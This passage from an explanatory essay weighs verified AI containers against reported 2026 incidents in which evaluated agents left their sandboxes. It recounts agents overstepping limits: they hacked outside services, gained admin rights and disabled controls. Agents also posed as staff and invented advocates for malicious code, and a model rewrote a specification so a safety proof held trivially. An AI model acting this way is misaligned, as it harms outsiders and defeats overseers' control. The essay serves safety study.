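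For comparison, they repeated the procedure and let the AI see the code. The document-searching agent was supposed to open only approved documents, but the template for the safety property mentioned only tools. The AI that could see the code noticed the mismatch and left the list of tool calls permanently empty. "Every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls, and nothing restricted which documents the agent opened. This specification passed all three tests, and Dafny accepted the proof. The AI that could not see the code had counted opening a document as a tool call, so its specification did restrict which documents the agent could open.

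The proof checker worked correctly in both cases, but the specification was wrong, and an automatic checker is little help in finding that kind of error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found the same weakness across the field. Translations from plain language into formal rules usually have correct syntax but often get the meaning wrong, so a proof based on them can give false assurance. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's whole plan against formal rules before the agent starts, then blocks any tool call that breaks them while the agent runs. An AI model writes the initial rules from plain-language policies, such as an airline's conditions for cancelling a ticket, so the survey's warning applies to this system too.

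### When the action is a shell command

The strength of a guarantee also depends on which actions are on the list. Suppose an engineer replaces Answer(p, q) with Shell(c), where c is any text, and the container runs c as a command. Dafny can still prove that the AI performs only Shell actions. But a command can delete files, send data or start another program, so the proof rules out almost nothing. To enforce a useful policy, the container would have to work out what an arbitrary program will do before running it.

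Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a general-purpose shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", which means that the system is only as safe as the shell. They conclude that designers should keep the list of actions narrow. But a shell is what makes a programming agent useful, so isolation again conflicts with usefulness. Designers could instead offer separate actions for running tests or editing one folder, but a test is a program that the agent may have written.

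Similarly, a proof that the agent calls only approved tools does not cover what those tools do. The policy can restrict their inputs and keep running totals, which helps prevent some abuses. For example, a limit of £100 per payment would still let an agent make a thousand payments. A limit on total spending would prevent this, but the proof can cover that limit only if someone thinks to include it in the policy.

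### Verified kernels

A verified framework still runs on an operating system. The best evidence that people can verify an operating system's core is seL4, a *microkernel*. A microkernel is the small part of an operating system that has full control of the machine and decides which programs may use which memory and devices.

In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) described a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and proved by refinement that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The work took about 20 person-years, including about nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Programs running on the kernel can make any request, so this proof, too, holds whatever those programs do.

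The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. It also proved that a suitably configured kernel stops programs from influencing each other through memory or messages except where the configuration allows it, which is a form of noninterference. That proof doesn't cover influence through timing, and all the proofs still assume that the hardware works correctly.

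The US defence research agency DARPA tested verified software on vehicles in its HACMS programme. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, reports that seL4 and other components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. In one test, the attackers began with full control of a virtual machine on the aircraft's computer, much as a boxed AI would, and failed to reach the rest of the system.

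HACMS is good evidence that proofs about ordinary code can make real systems much harder to attack. *A list of core AI safety problems* goes too far in citing it as a demonstration that an "unhackable" software environment is possible. The attackers' failure shows only that some skilled people did not find a way out in the time they had, and the proofs depend on assumptions about the hardware.

The larger difficulty is scale. Ammann notes that the effort needed for a proof has historically risen steeply with the size of the system, and the software that runs a modern AI is far larger than seL4. davidad accepts that verifying it would take a lot of engineering, but he believes it would work.

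AI may reduce the work of proving software secure. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, describes a four-week project in which AI agents proved security properties of parts of the Signal messaging protocol. They found no new flaws. When the researchers tried older versions with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and showed that the proof could not succeed with them present. The project covered only parts of the protocol, built on earlier verification by Signal's developers, and had people review the work at key stages. It therefore doesn't show that AI could help verify a whole operating system, but proofs about container software are probably becoming easier to produce.

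### Kumar's boxed oracle

Kumar had already verified a box for an AI in 2018, using the factoring task. His specification takes the question, the AI's answer and a random character, and determines both what the box prints and what reward the AI receives:

- If any of the three is missing or badly formed, the box prints an error and the reward is 0.
- If the character's code is below 128, which happens half the time when the character is random, the box prints p and q and the reward is 0.
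- Otherwise, the box prints "(answer erased)", and the reward is 1 if p × q = n and 0 if not.

The AI is rewarded only when nobody sees its answer, which is meant to remove any incentive to influence readers. The container is therefore also used to shape the AI's goals.

Kumar produced the box's machine code with CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. He also described a way to remove the need to trust the processor. In a separate demonstration, a verified compiler ran on Silver, a simple processor with a verified design. People still had to trust the tools that turn the processor's design into a circuit, the external memory, and the formal requirements. Kumar concluded that verifying complex systems is feasible when their specifications are precise, although the work is very different from normal software development.

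The specification is only a few lines long, yet one of its comments is wrong. The comment labels the branch for codes below 128 as the "erasure event", but the box prints the answer on that branch. The mistake is harmless while the two branches are equally likely. If somebody relied on the comment and lowered the threshold to make erasures rare, the box would erase nearly every answer.

The specification also covers only the relation between the box's inputs and its outputs, not how long the box takes to print a line or what else the AI's own code might do to the computer. Kumar listed protection against all other influence as a requirement, but a rule about printed text cannot express that requirement.

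### Tracking where data came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which protects agents from a narrower threat called *prompt injection*, where an outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read. For example, a user asks an assistant to send an invoice to her accountant, but an email in her inbox contains a hidden instruction to send it to someone else.

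CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts facts from it, but cannot use any tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every piece of data with its source and permitted recipients. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy. If the user asks to email an accountant and the address came from a stranger's email, the interpreter can block the message or ask the user to confirm it.

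In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks and attacks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. The guarantees reduced the agent's usefulness modestly, and much less than restricting an AI to yes/no answers would.

But CaMeL's design assumes that the user and the model that writes the program are trustworthy. If that model had aims of its own, its program would still carry the authority of the user's request, and CaMeL would label the model's choices as trustworthy. Moon and Varshney's proof doesn't assume that the AI is trustworthy, but it covers a much simpler set of actions. CaMeL also doesn't stop a malicious email from making the assistant summarise it falsely if the summary goes only to the user.

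### Releasing only certified plans

CaMeL and Moon and Varshney's container check actions one at a time. davidad would have the box check a complete plan before releasing it, much as *Soteria* checks an agent's plan before the agent starts. A superintelligent AI would search for a way to do a limited task, such as supplying clean water. Its plan would leave the box only with a *certificate*, meaning evidence checkable by a simple program. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes such certificates as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a model of the world, satisfies its specification.

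People would check the specification and the model of the world, because a requirement is usually much simpler than a design that meets it. A small, verified program would check the certificate, so people would not have to understand the plan, which might be far too complicated for them.

Since the world is uncertain, a certificate would usually limit the probability of disaster. Suppose that the water in a tank rises or falls by 1 centimetre each minute with equal chance. The process stops safely if the level reaches 0, and the tank overflows at 50. The level is now 1. As its certificate, the AI offers the function V(x) = x/50, where x is the level. The checker confirms three facts:

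- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 when the tank overflows.
- On average, V does not increase from one minute to the next.

A standard theorem then guarantees that the chance of ever overflowing is at most V's starting value, 1/50, or 2 per cent. Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale. Finding one for a complicated system can be extremely hard, but checking it is much easier, and the guarantee doesn't depend on who found the function or why.

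The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the world. If the level actually rises 60 per cent of the time, the chance of an overflow is about 33 per cent, even though the certificate was valid for the model people wrote down.

A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* doubted that the method could work even in principle, because a realistic model would have too many states to check. Grouping similar states makes the calculation manageable but less precise. davidad replied that the bounds can remain valid despite the grouping, but might become too loose to be useful. In that case no plan would leave the box, so the project would fail harmlessly. He agreed that existing methods would probably not scale, and thought the hard part was building a good enough framework for modelling the world.

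### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded davidad's idea since 2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a verified "gatekeeper", and so build support for releasing powerful AI only behind one.

The programme has since changed direction. It had set aside £18 million for an organisation that would train AI models to use its tools, but davidad stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. Nora Ammann later took over as director, and davidad became an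 adviser.

In her May 2026 plan, Ammann also gives a political reason for the change. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight funded cybersecurity projects, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems such as energy grids, but it is still looking for teams to build verified security products. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, and attackers equipped with AI will test the results.

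The programme therefore now focuses mostly on proving ordinary software correct, the part of davidad's proposal with the best record. If it succeeds, it could supply better containers. It will provide much less evidence on whether people can write a specification and a world model good enough to judge a superintelligence's plans.

### What the boundary leaves out

A container that blocks forbidden actions may still fail to get the job done safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes an experiment with agents that carry out customer transactions, in which blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe, completed tasks. For example, an agent stopped halfway through a refund may leave the account in an unintended state. *Soteria* is designed to address this by giving the agent a verified plan to return to after a blocked action. The survey found no existing approach that combines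 sound and complete checking, scalability, rules that capture the intended meaning, and preserved usefulness.

The more basic objection is that a permitted action can still have harmful content. Suppose an AI may perform Send(recipient, text), and the container allows messages only to one engineer. A proof can establish that nobody else ever receives a message, but not that the text is true or that following its advice is safe. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method for this reason, and they want other safeguards that work on the model itself.

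Factoring avoids the problem because the container can check the content of "7 13" as easily as its format. Few questions that people would want to ask an advanced AI have answers that are this easy to check. If the engineer's message contains a design for a new drug, no short calculation can show whether the drug is safe. If the message contains a program, the engineer may run it on another computer, where the container cannot control what it does.

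## What have the containment failures of 2026 shown?

Moon and Varshney's proof depends on effect exclusivity, which means that the AI has no way around the verified interface. In 2026, several AI companies and testing organisations found that similar assumptions of their own were wrong, because AI agents they were testing had reached computers or people outside the test.

Most of these incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The testers often switched off the filters that commercial products use to block dangerous requests, to see the most a model could do. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, the summer's cases at four companies had distinct causes. A verified container would prevent some of these failures and have no effect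 on others.

### A message board in a shared service

The largest incident began with messages between sandboxes at OpenAI. Agents often needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package service that many sandboxes shared. The service was an intended channel, set up partly to keep the agents from contacting the public internet directly.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the trouble to 8 May, when an agent in a training run needed files it could not reach for its task. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service, failed, and left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking others to upload a file it lacked. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own, using the access OpenAI had given them for fetching software.

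The assumption that separate runs could not influence each other failed. Lampson's list of leaks already included shared files, so OpenAI's engineers did not need a new theory of channels to foresee this leak.

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert traced it to an evaluation that was using the service as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. The service crashed on 4 July, and responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board.

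### A way out that nobody knew about

On 8 July, agents found another way to leave messages in the package service. They also began to reach the internet through a flaw in the service that OpenAI had not known about.

The agents' task was to write working attacks on test software, but many looked for the answers instead. They searched Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into its production systems, ran code on 41 of the worker programs behind its dataset service, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account and an application that belonged to customers of two other companies. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that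 seemed related to the tests.

Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

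Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, twelve days after its own agents had started to reach the internet, OpenAI found evidence that they were involved. Meanwhile, agents running a different model had found material that earlier runs had left in the package service, and used it to regain administrator control. Babcock and colleagues wanted a container to return to a clean state after every test to prevent this kind of carryover.

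The engineers had opened the package service on purpose, but they misjudged what an agent could make it do. Lampson worried that a designer would leave channels off the list, but even a complete list gives no protection if it is wrong about where one of them leads.

### Routes that testers believed were closed

Other incidents resulted from mistakes in test setup. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), one of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* attributes the failure to a mistake in an outside firm's evaluation, which gave the agents unintended internet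 access. The testers had assumed that their settings blocked this access.

Google had a similar incident in May, when its Gemini model got into three companies' websites during a test by the security firm Irregular. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge and the Wall Street Journal, Google said the model mistook the websites for part of the exercise and stopped in all three cases. Google therefore called it "mistaken identity" and did not disclose it until the Journal asked. The test depended on the model reaching only its intended targets. Irregular was also involved in similar incidents with models from Meta and OpenAI.

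According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and settings often differ between experiments. The problems arose in one of its most sophisticated sets of tests, where it considers controlled internet access sometimes essential for realism. Under these conditions, an engineer has two or three days to make sure that no other route to the internet is open, and has to do so again for each experiment.

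AI systems can also send information out through a connection that its designers thought was read-only. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* presents about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on public wikis, mostly on an almost abandoned German-language site. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. They apparently had permission to read the web but not write to it, and they used the wikis to share answers to a timed research task. The findings are preliminary because the outside researchers could see only the posts, but they support Turchin's point that internet access is hard to make read-only.

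### Access that testers allowed

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. No agent left its sandbox, but according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs.

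Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The five remaining models took none in 44 runs. These figures are weak evidence of how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere, because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to argue for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on someone being vigilant. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data. AISI then stopped every run within about an hour.

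The testers wrongly assumed that agents would use the internet only for the intended purpose. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. This unstated expectation was therefore the public's only protection. A proof about the sandbox could have been correct and still not have prevented any of the 19 actions.

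### Blocking routes one at a time

In October, the company Trajectory Labs ran an alignment experiment that failed in several of these ways, one after another. It wanted to see what agents would do with an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently confirmed this.

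TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* describes how about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website on 20 October. Epoch noticed and gave them a way to write to its staff. In three hours it received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs had not asked Epoch's permission, and it learned what had happened only when it read the agents' transcripts.

The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents identified it as a copy and reached the real site. The testers blocked the addresses the agents were using, and later all direct connections, but each time an agent found another way to the site's public pages. Agents also used a shared store of software packages as a message board, as OpenAI's agents had done five months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026),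 the October events exposed no private data.

From 26 October, Epoch consented to further tests with internet access. Trajectory Labs also ran some agents with no network, behind a mock control that appeared to be blocking their connection. The agents disabled the control in all three complete runs, but removing the network contained them, which blocking particular routes had not done. The company suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

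### Changes to the containers

On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the evaluation, cut off outgoing network access from its research sandboxes and blocked the package service, which it then removed from them altogether. It also began to require a small virtual machine around each workload. Its longer-term plan has several parts:

- High-risk workloads may not have any route to the internet, including an indirect one through another service.
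- Other outgoing connections may go only to an approved list of destinations.
- Two separate layers of network controls enforce these limits, so that one failure does not open a way out.
- A workload cannot change its own network boundary.
- OpenAI's own models regularly attack the research environment to look for gaps.

AISI is adding finer controls to its simulated networks, and its testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test. In its view, "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Tom's Hardware France's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs now recommends strictly isolated environments even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

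An incident on 20 September suggests that such changes are hard to complete. An agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. This was another route that the company had thought was closed, and the incident came after it had announced stronger controls. According to a lawsuit by California's attorney general, as summarised by IBTimes UK, OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. The August plan required staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI afterwards said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

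California filed the suit on 16 November. The state claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, although the company had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these claims, and the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. According to Inc. Russia (2026), OpenAI denied systematically neglecting safety and argued that California was singling it out for a risk that every large developer faces.

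The true number of containment failures is probably much larger than the number disclosed, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Mills reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though some may turn out to be trivial (*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, 2026).

### What this means for verified containers

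None of this refutes the case for verified containers. The sandboxes were conventional and had no formal proofs, and many of the agents had been asked to find vulnerabilities. AISI's agents had internet access from the start, so their behaviour is no evidence of how strong a sandbox can be.

The details give verification some support. One of the flaws at OpenAI let an agent with ordinary access to the package service gain administrator rights, and a proof that the service never allows this would have ruled out the flaw. On 19 July, agents took over a machine through a publicly known flaw in its operating system, which is the kind of failure that verified kernels such as seL4 are meant to prevent. Every disclosed route ran through networks, software or people, and none involved heat, sound or radio. That is only weak evidence about physical channels, since the agents had easier routes and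 the testers were probably not listening for radio signals.

It is less clear that a verified container would have kept OpenAI's agents in. Suppose the box had allowed only one action, Fetch(package), and engineers had proved that the AI could do nothing else. The request would still have gone to the package service, and the proof would not have covered what the service did next. The shell command raised the same problem. To extend the guarantee, the engineers would also have had to verify the service, which was another company's commercial product, and everything the service could reach.

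The other difficulty is that large organisations keep changing. OpenAI wrote that security gaps often appear when people make several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, and concluded that it is not enough to establish a guarantee once. Effect exclusivity is a claim about a whole installation on a particular day. At OpenAI, one team knew in May that agents were getting out, and other staff knew in June about the message board, but the people running incident response had not connected these facts by July, so nobody there could have said whether effect exclusivity held.

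This is stronger evidence against channel guarantees in large shared research environments than against channel guarantees in general. A single computer with no network and no shared services has far fewer routes to check, and the runs without a network at Trajectory Labs were close to that. But nobody can use such a machine to test how an agent uses the internet, which several of these testers wanted to learn.

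### Training did not prevent it either

These models had also been trained to behave well, but the training did not stop them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Their view is a reason to want internal safeguards as well, but the incidents show that existing ones are unreliable.

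Part of OpenAI's training had made the problem worse. In one exercise, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack. Nobody had intended to teach it, but there were so many exercises that some were broken, and the rewards favoured agents that found a way round the fault.

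Several incidents involved tasks that were impossible or appeared to be. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July evaluation, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Errors in AISI's instructions sometimes made its challenge look unsolvable within the rules, and Trajectory Labs deliberately made its task impossible. This doesn't explain every case, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

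Some evidence suggests that internal safeguards help. If Google's account is right, Gemini stopped of its own accord after the test's boundary had failed, although it had already got in. OpenAI also repeated its evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. In preliminary tests, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, but this result does not guarantee that a model will never do so. A hundredfold reduction among the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face would still have left about seven taking part, and any of them could have posted what it found for the others to use.

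## Which internal properties can be guaranteed by design?

Some properties of an AI system follow from its design and hold regardless of what it later learns. Its developers choose what information it receives and which results to reward, and researchers have tried to derive guarantees from both choices.

### What the algorithm can know

In *Side-channels*, davidad thought it much easier to stop information leaking into a computation than out of one. Let x be everything a program receives, let y = f(x) be what it computes, and let W be a fact about the outside world, such as how a certain virus infects cells. If the machine computes the deterministic function f correctly, then

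P(y | x, W) = P(y | x).

Once x is fixed, the output is the same whether W is true or false. This is Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference with the roles reversed, because here the outside world must not influence the AI.

The program might still infer W from x, so the designers must also choose inputs that reveal nothing about W. davidad's test is whether the inputs would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like creatures had built the AI and atoms obeyed different laws.

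Self-play in the board game Go produces training data with no information about human psychology. A program such as AlphaZero starts with the rules and generates its own games, so it can't learn how to flatter an operator, however strong it becomes. For engineering, davidad suggested training on a simulator of Newtonian physics filled with randomly shaped objects. This would make the AI more useful but also give it more information about our world. The usual collections of web text and online video can't keep an AI from learning about human psychology, because they are full of information about people.

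The sandbox must deny the program a clock, network access, random numbers and anything else that varies between runs, and it must use error-correcting memory. davidad called this "relatively elementary sandboxing", although he acknowledged that ordinary sandboxes don't provide it and that AI laboratories don't work this way by default. Blockchains provide a precedent. They run small programs called smart contracts on many computers at once, and these programs have to be fully deterministic so that all the computers get the same result.

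### Objections from real hardware

Commenters on *Side-channels* looked for ways in which a real computer doesn't behave like a mathematical function, and one is rounding. Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A program that adds up a long list on eight processor cores could therefore infer from the rounding errors how the machine had divided the work. From that, it might guess the type of processor and where to attack it.

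davidad replied that binary floating-point arithmetic is such a natural choice that alien engineers would probably use it too, so it reveals little about our world. He would filter out the details that differ between manufacturers. The commenter answered that every small design decision gives away a few more bits. Neither point contradicts the formula, because the rounding rules are part of f. But the designers have to count the machine's arithmetic among the things they are telling the AI.

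Large AI systems also run on many processors at once. If a result depends on which processor finishes first, it contains information about timing. Combining the results in a fixed order prevents this, but leaves some processors idle while they wait for others. davidad expected no noticeable loss of speed compared with the best practice of 2022, because large training runs had already adopted fixed orders for other reasons.

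Hardware faults are a more basic problem, because a faulty machine no longer computes f. davidad cited a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. He put the training of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at 1 to 3 million device-hours. On those figures, the expected number of faults for the run is between 0.0002 and 0.06. For a run 1,000 times as long, it would be between 0.2 and 60, but a bit flipped by a cosmic ray is random and carries no information about virology.

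That reply is convincing for random faults, but less so for faults the program can cause on purpose, such as bit flips caused by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. A commenter suggested that a program might use those flips as a crude clock, by counting how many accesses it takes to flip a bit with other instructions in between. With a clock, it could try timing attacks like Spectre. The commenter wasn't sure this would work, and davidad was confident that attacks of this type fail without access to something nondeterministic. The dispute is over whether real hardware can prevent that access.

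A later post, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, claims that with careful data and a deterministic sandbox, the AI has "0 probability" of learning anything its makers withheld. This claim is too strong because the post correctly argues that nothing can be learned from random errors, but its argument doesn't cover errors that the program provokes.

A guarantee that an AI knows nothing about people is most useful for narrow tasks. Anyone who asks the AI to design a real bridge must tell it about the traffic, the materials and the site. If the AI keeps learning from such questions, it will gradually learn about the people who ask them. An AI that knows nothing about people can also still give unsafe answers, such as a design for a bridge that falls down.

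### Paying only for unread answers

A useful oracle would usually need a lot of information about the world, including its readers. Designers can instead try to remove its incentive to influence them. Rewarding an oracle for accurate predictions creates this incentive, because a prediction can make itself come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with freedom in how it phrases an answer may choose a phrasing that has this effect. People who ask about future dangers instead want warnings that lead them to prevent those dangers.

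Kumar's factoring box rewarded the AI only when nobody saw its answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) had described this scheme, called a *counterfactual oracle*, for predictions about the world. Usually the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before people see its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic judge later rewards the oracle according to how accurately it predicted what happened.

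Let o be the answer, F the quantity it predicts, and E the event that the system erases the answer. The oracle's expected reward is

P(E) × (expected score if E happens) + (1 − P(E)) × 0.

When E happens, nobody reads the answer o, so o can't affect F. The other term is 0 whatever o is. The calculation therefore doesn't include the answer's effect on readers.

The score still has to favour honest predictions. Suppose the score is 100 − (F − o)², where o is the system's answer and F is the quantity it is predicting. If F has mean m and variance v when nobody reads the answer, the expected score is 100 − v − (m − o)², which is highest when o = m. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

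One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiments used companies whose profits respond to published forecasts. Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody saw a forecast. If people read the forecast o, the profit becomes 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of o, or 4.2 + 0.6o. The table compares two forecasts when the chance of erasure is 1 in 100.

| Forecast | Score if people read it | Score if nobody reads it | Expected reward with erasure |
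|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96.76 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 10.5 | 100 | 79.75 | 0.80 |

An ordinary oracle, which earns the score in the second column, would forecast 10.5, and making that forecast would cause it to come exactly true. The counterfactual oracle scores better by forecasting 6. If some forecast could persuade a reader to release the oracle, its score in the second column might be enormous, but the last column would not change.

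The chance of erasure scales every expected reward equally, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. It does affect how many answers people lose and how many questions training takes. At 1 in 100, an oracle that learns only from erased answers needs about 50,000 questions to get 500 training examples. The oracle also predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. In the experiment, a small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 companies almost perfectly when its forecasts were erased, but its published forecasts stayed wrong because publishing them changed the profits.

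Because the oracle's reward does not depend on how readers respond, Armstrong and O'Rourke put no limit on the length of its answers, unlike designs that allow only a few bits. They do require a judge that cannot be manipulated and a question that a machine can score. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if people test the treatment when the oracle's answer is erased.

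People must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the second oracle's answer also had a 1-in-100 chance of being erased, they would probably read it. The first oracle could anticipate this, and would then be predicting a world in which people had read a forecast.

The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* erases answers only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning, so the AI chooses each answer as if nobody would read it, but people read every one. People then have to be sure that the AI really plans with that model.

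### An agent in a sealed room

A counterfactual oracle needs an automatic judge, which rules out many tasks, such as proposing a promising research plan. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that a person could talk to and reward directly. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), explains the danger the design is meant to avoid. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, would probably learn that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. If it found a way to take over the world and control that key, it would do so.

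The new agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with one human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing a button to open the door ends the episode, and BoMAI gets 0 for any steps that remain. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. By the time anything it has said can affect the outside world, that episode's rewards are already fixed, so gaining power outside would not increase them.

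The operator could carry a message out of the room or signal through the walls, so the box has to contain the operator as well as the computer. In the proposed design, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, and types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues thought that a nation or a large company could afford it. They assumed, among other things, that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only body and clothes. They left open the engineering problem of how to stop vibrations from passing through the solid supports that hold up the glass box.

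### What the agent has to believe

BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise, and sealing the room doesn't determine what it will conclude. Cohen and colleagues worried about two possible explanations. The reward could be the number the operator types, or it could be the number stored in a certain memory cell, which somebody might change after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both explanations make the same predictions, so no amount of evidence can distinguish them. But an agent that believed the second might try to persuade the operator to have the cell altered later.

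The proposed solution is to make BoMAI prefer explanations that use little memory. Each explanation, or *world-model*, is a program that predicts observations and rewards. BoMAI gives it a starting weight proportional to βˡ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 and l is the amount of memory the program uses during an episode. With β = ½, a program that needs ten more memory cells than an otherwise equal one starts with 1/1,024 of its weight. If the two always predict equally well, that ratio never changes. BoMAI plans with only the most probable model, so the program that needs more memory has no influence.

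The program can use unlimited memory between episodes, so a model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens can leave all calculations about that world until the episode ends. The tampering model has to compute what the operator will do outside before it can predict the current reward, so it should need more memory during the episode.

A world-model is *benign* if the rewards it predicts do not depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI's actions in that episode have caused. The main safety theorem is

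lim P(from some episode onwards, every model BoMAI uses is benign) = 1, as β → 0.

The proof combines three statements:

1. BoMAI's chosen model eventually predicts the results of its own behaviour very accurately.
2. Any model that is this accurate but not benign uses more memory than the true model.
3. If β is small enough, BoMAI will probably end up always choosing models that use no more memory than the true one.

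A non-benign model would have to use more memory than the true model and also no more memory than the true model, which is impossible.

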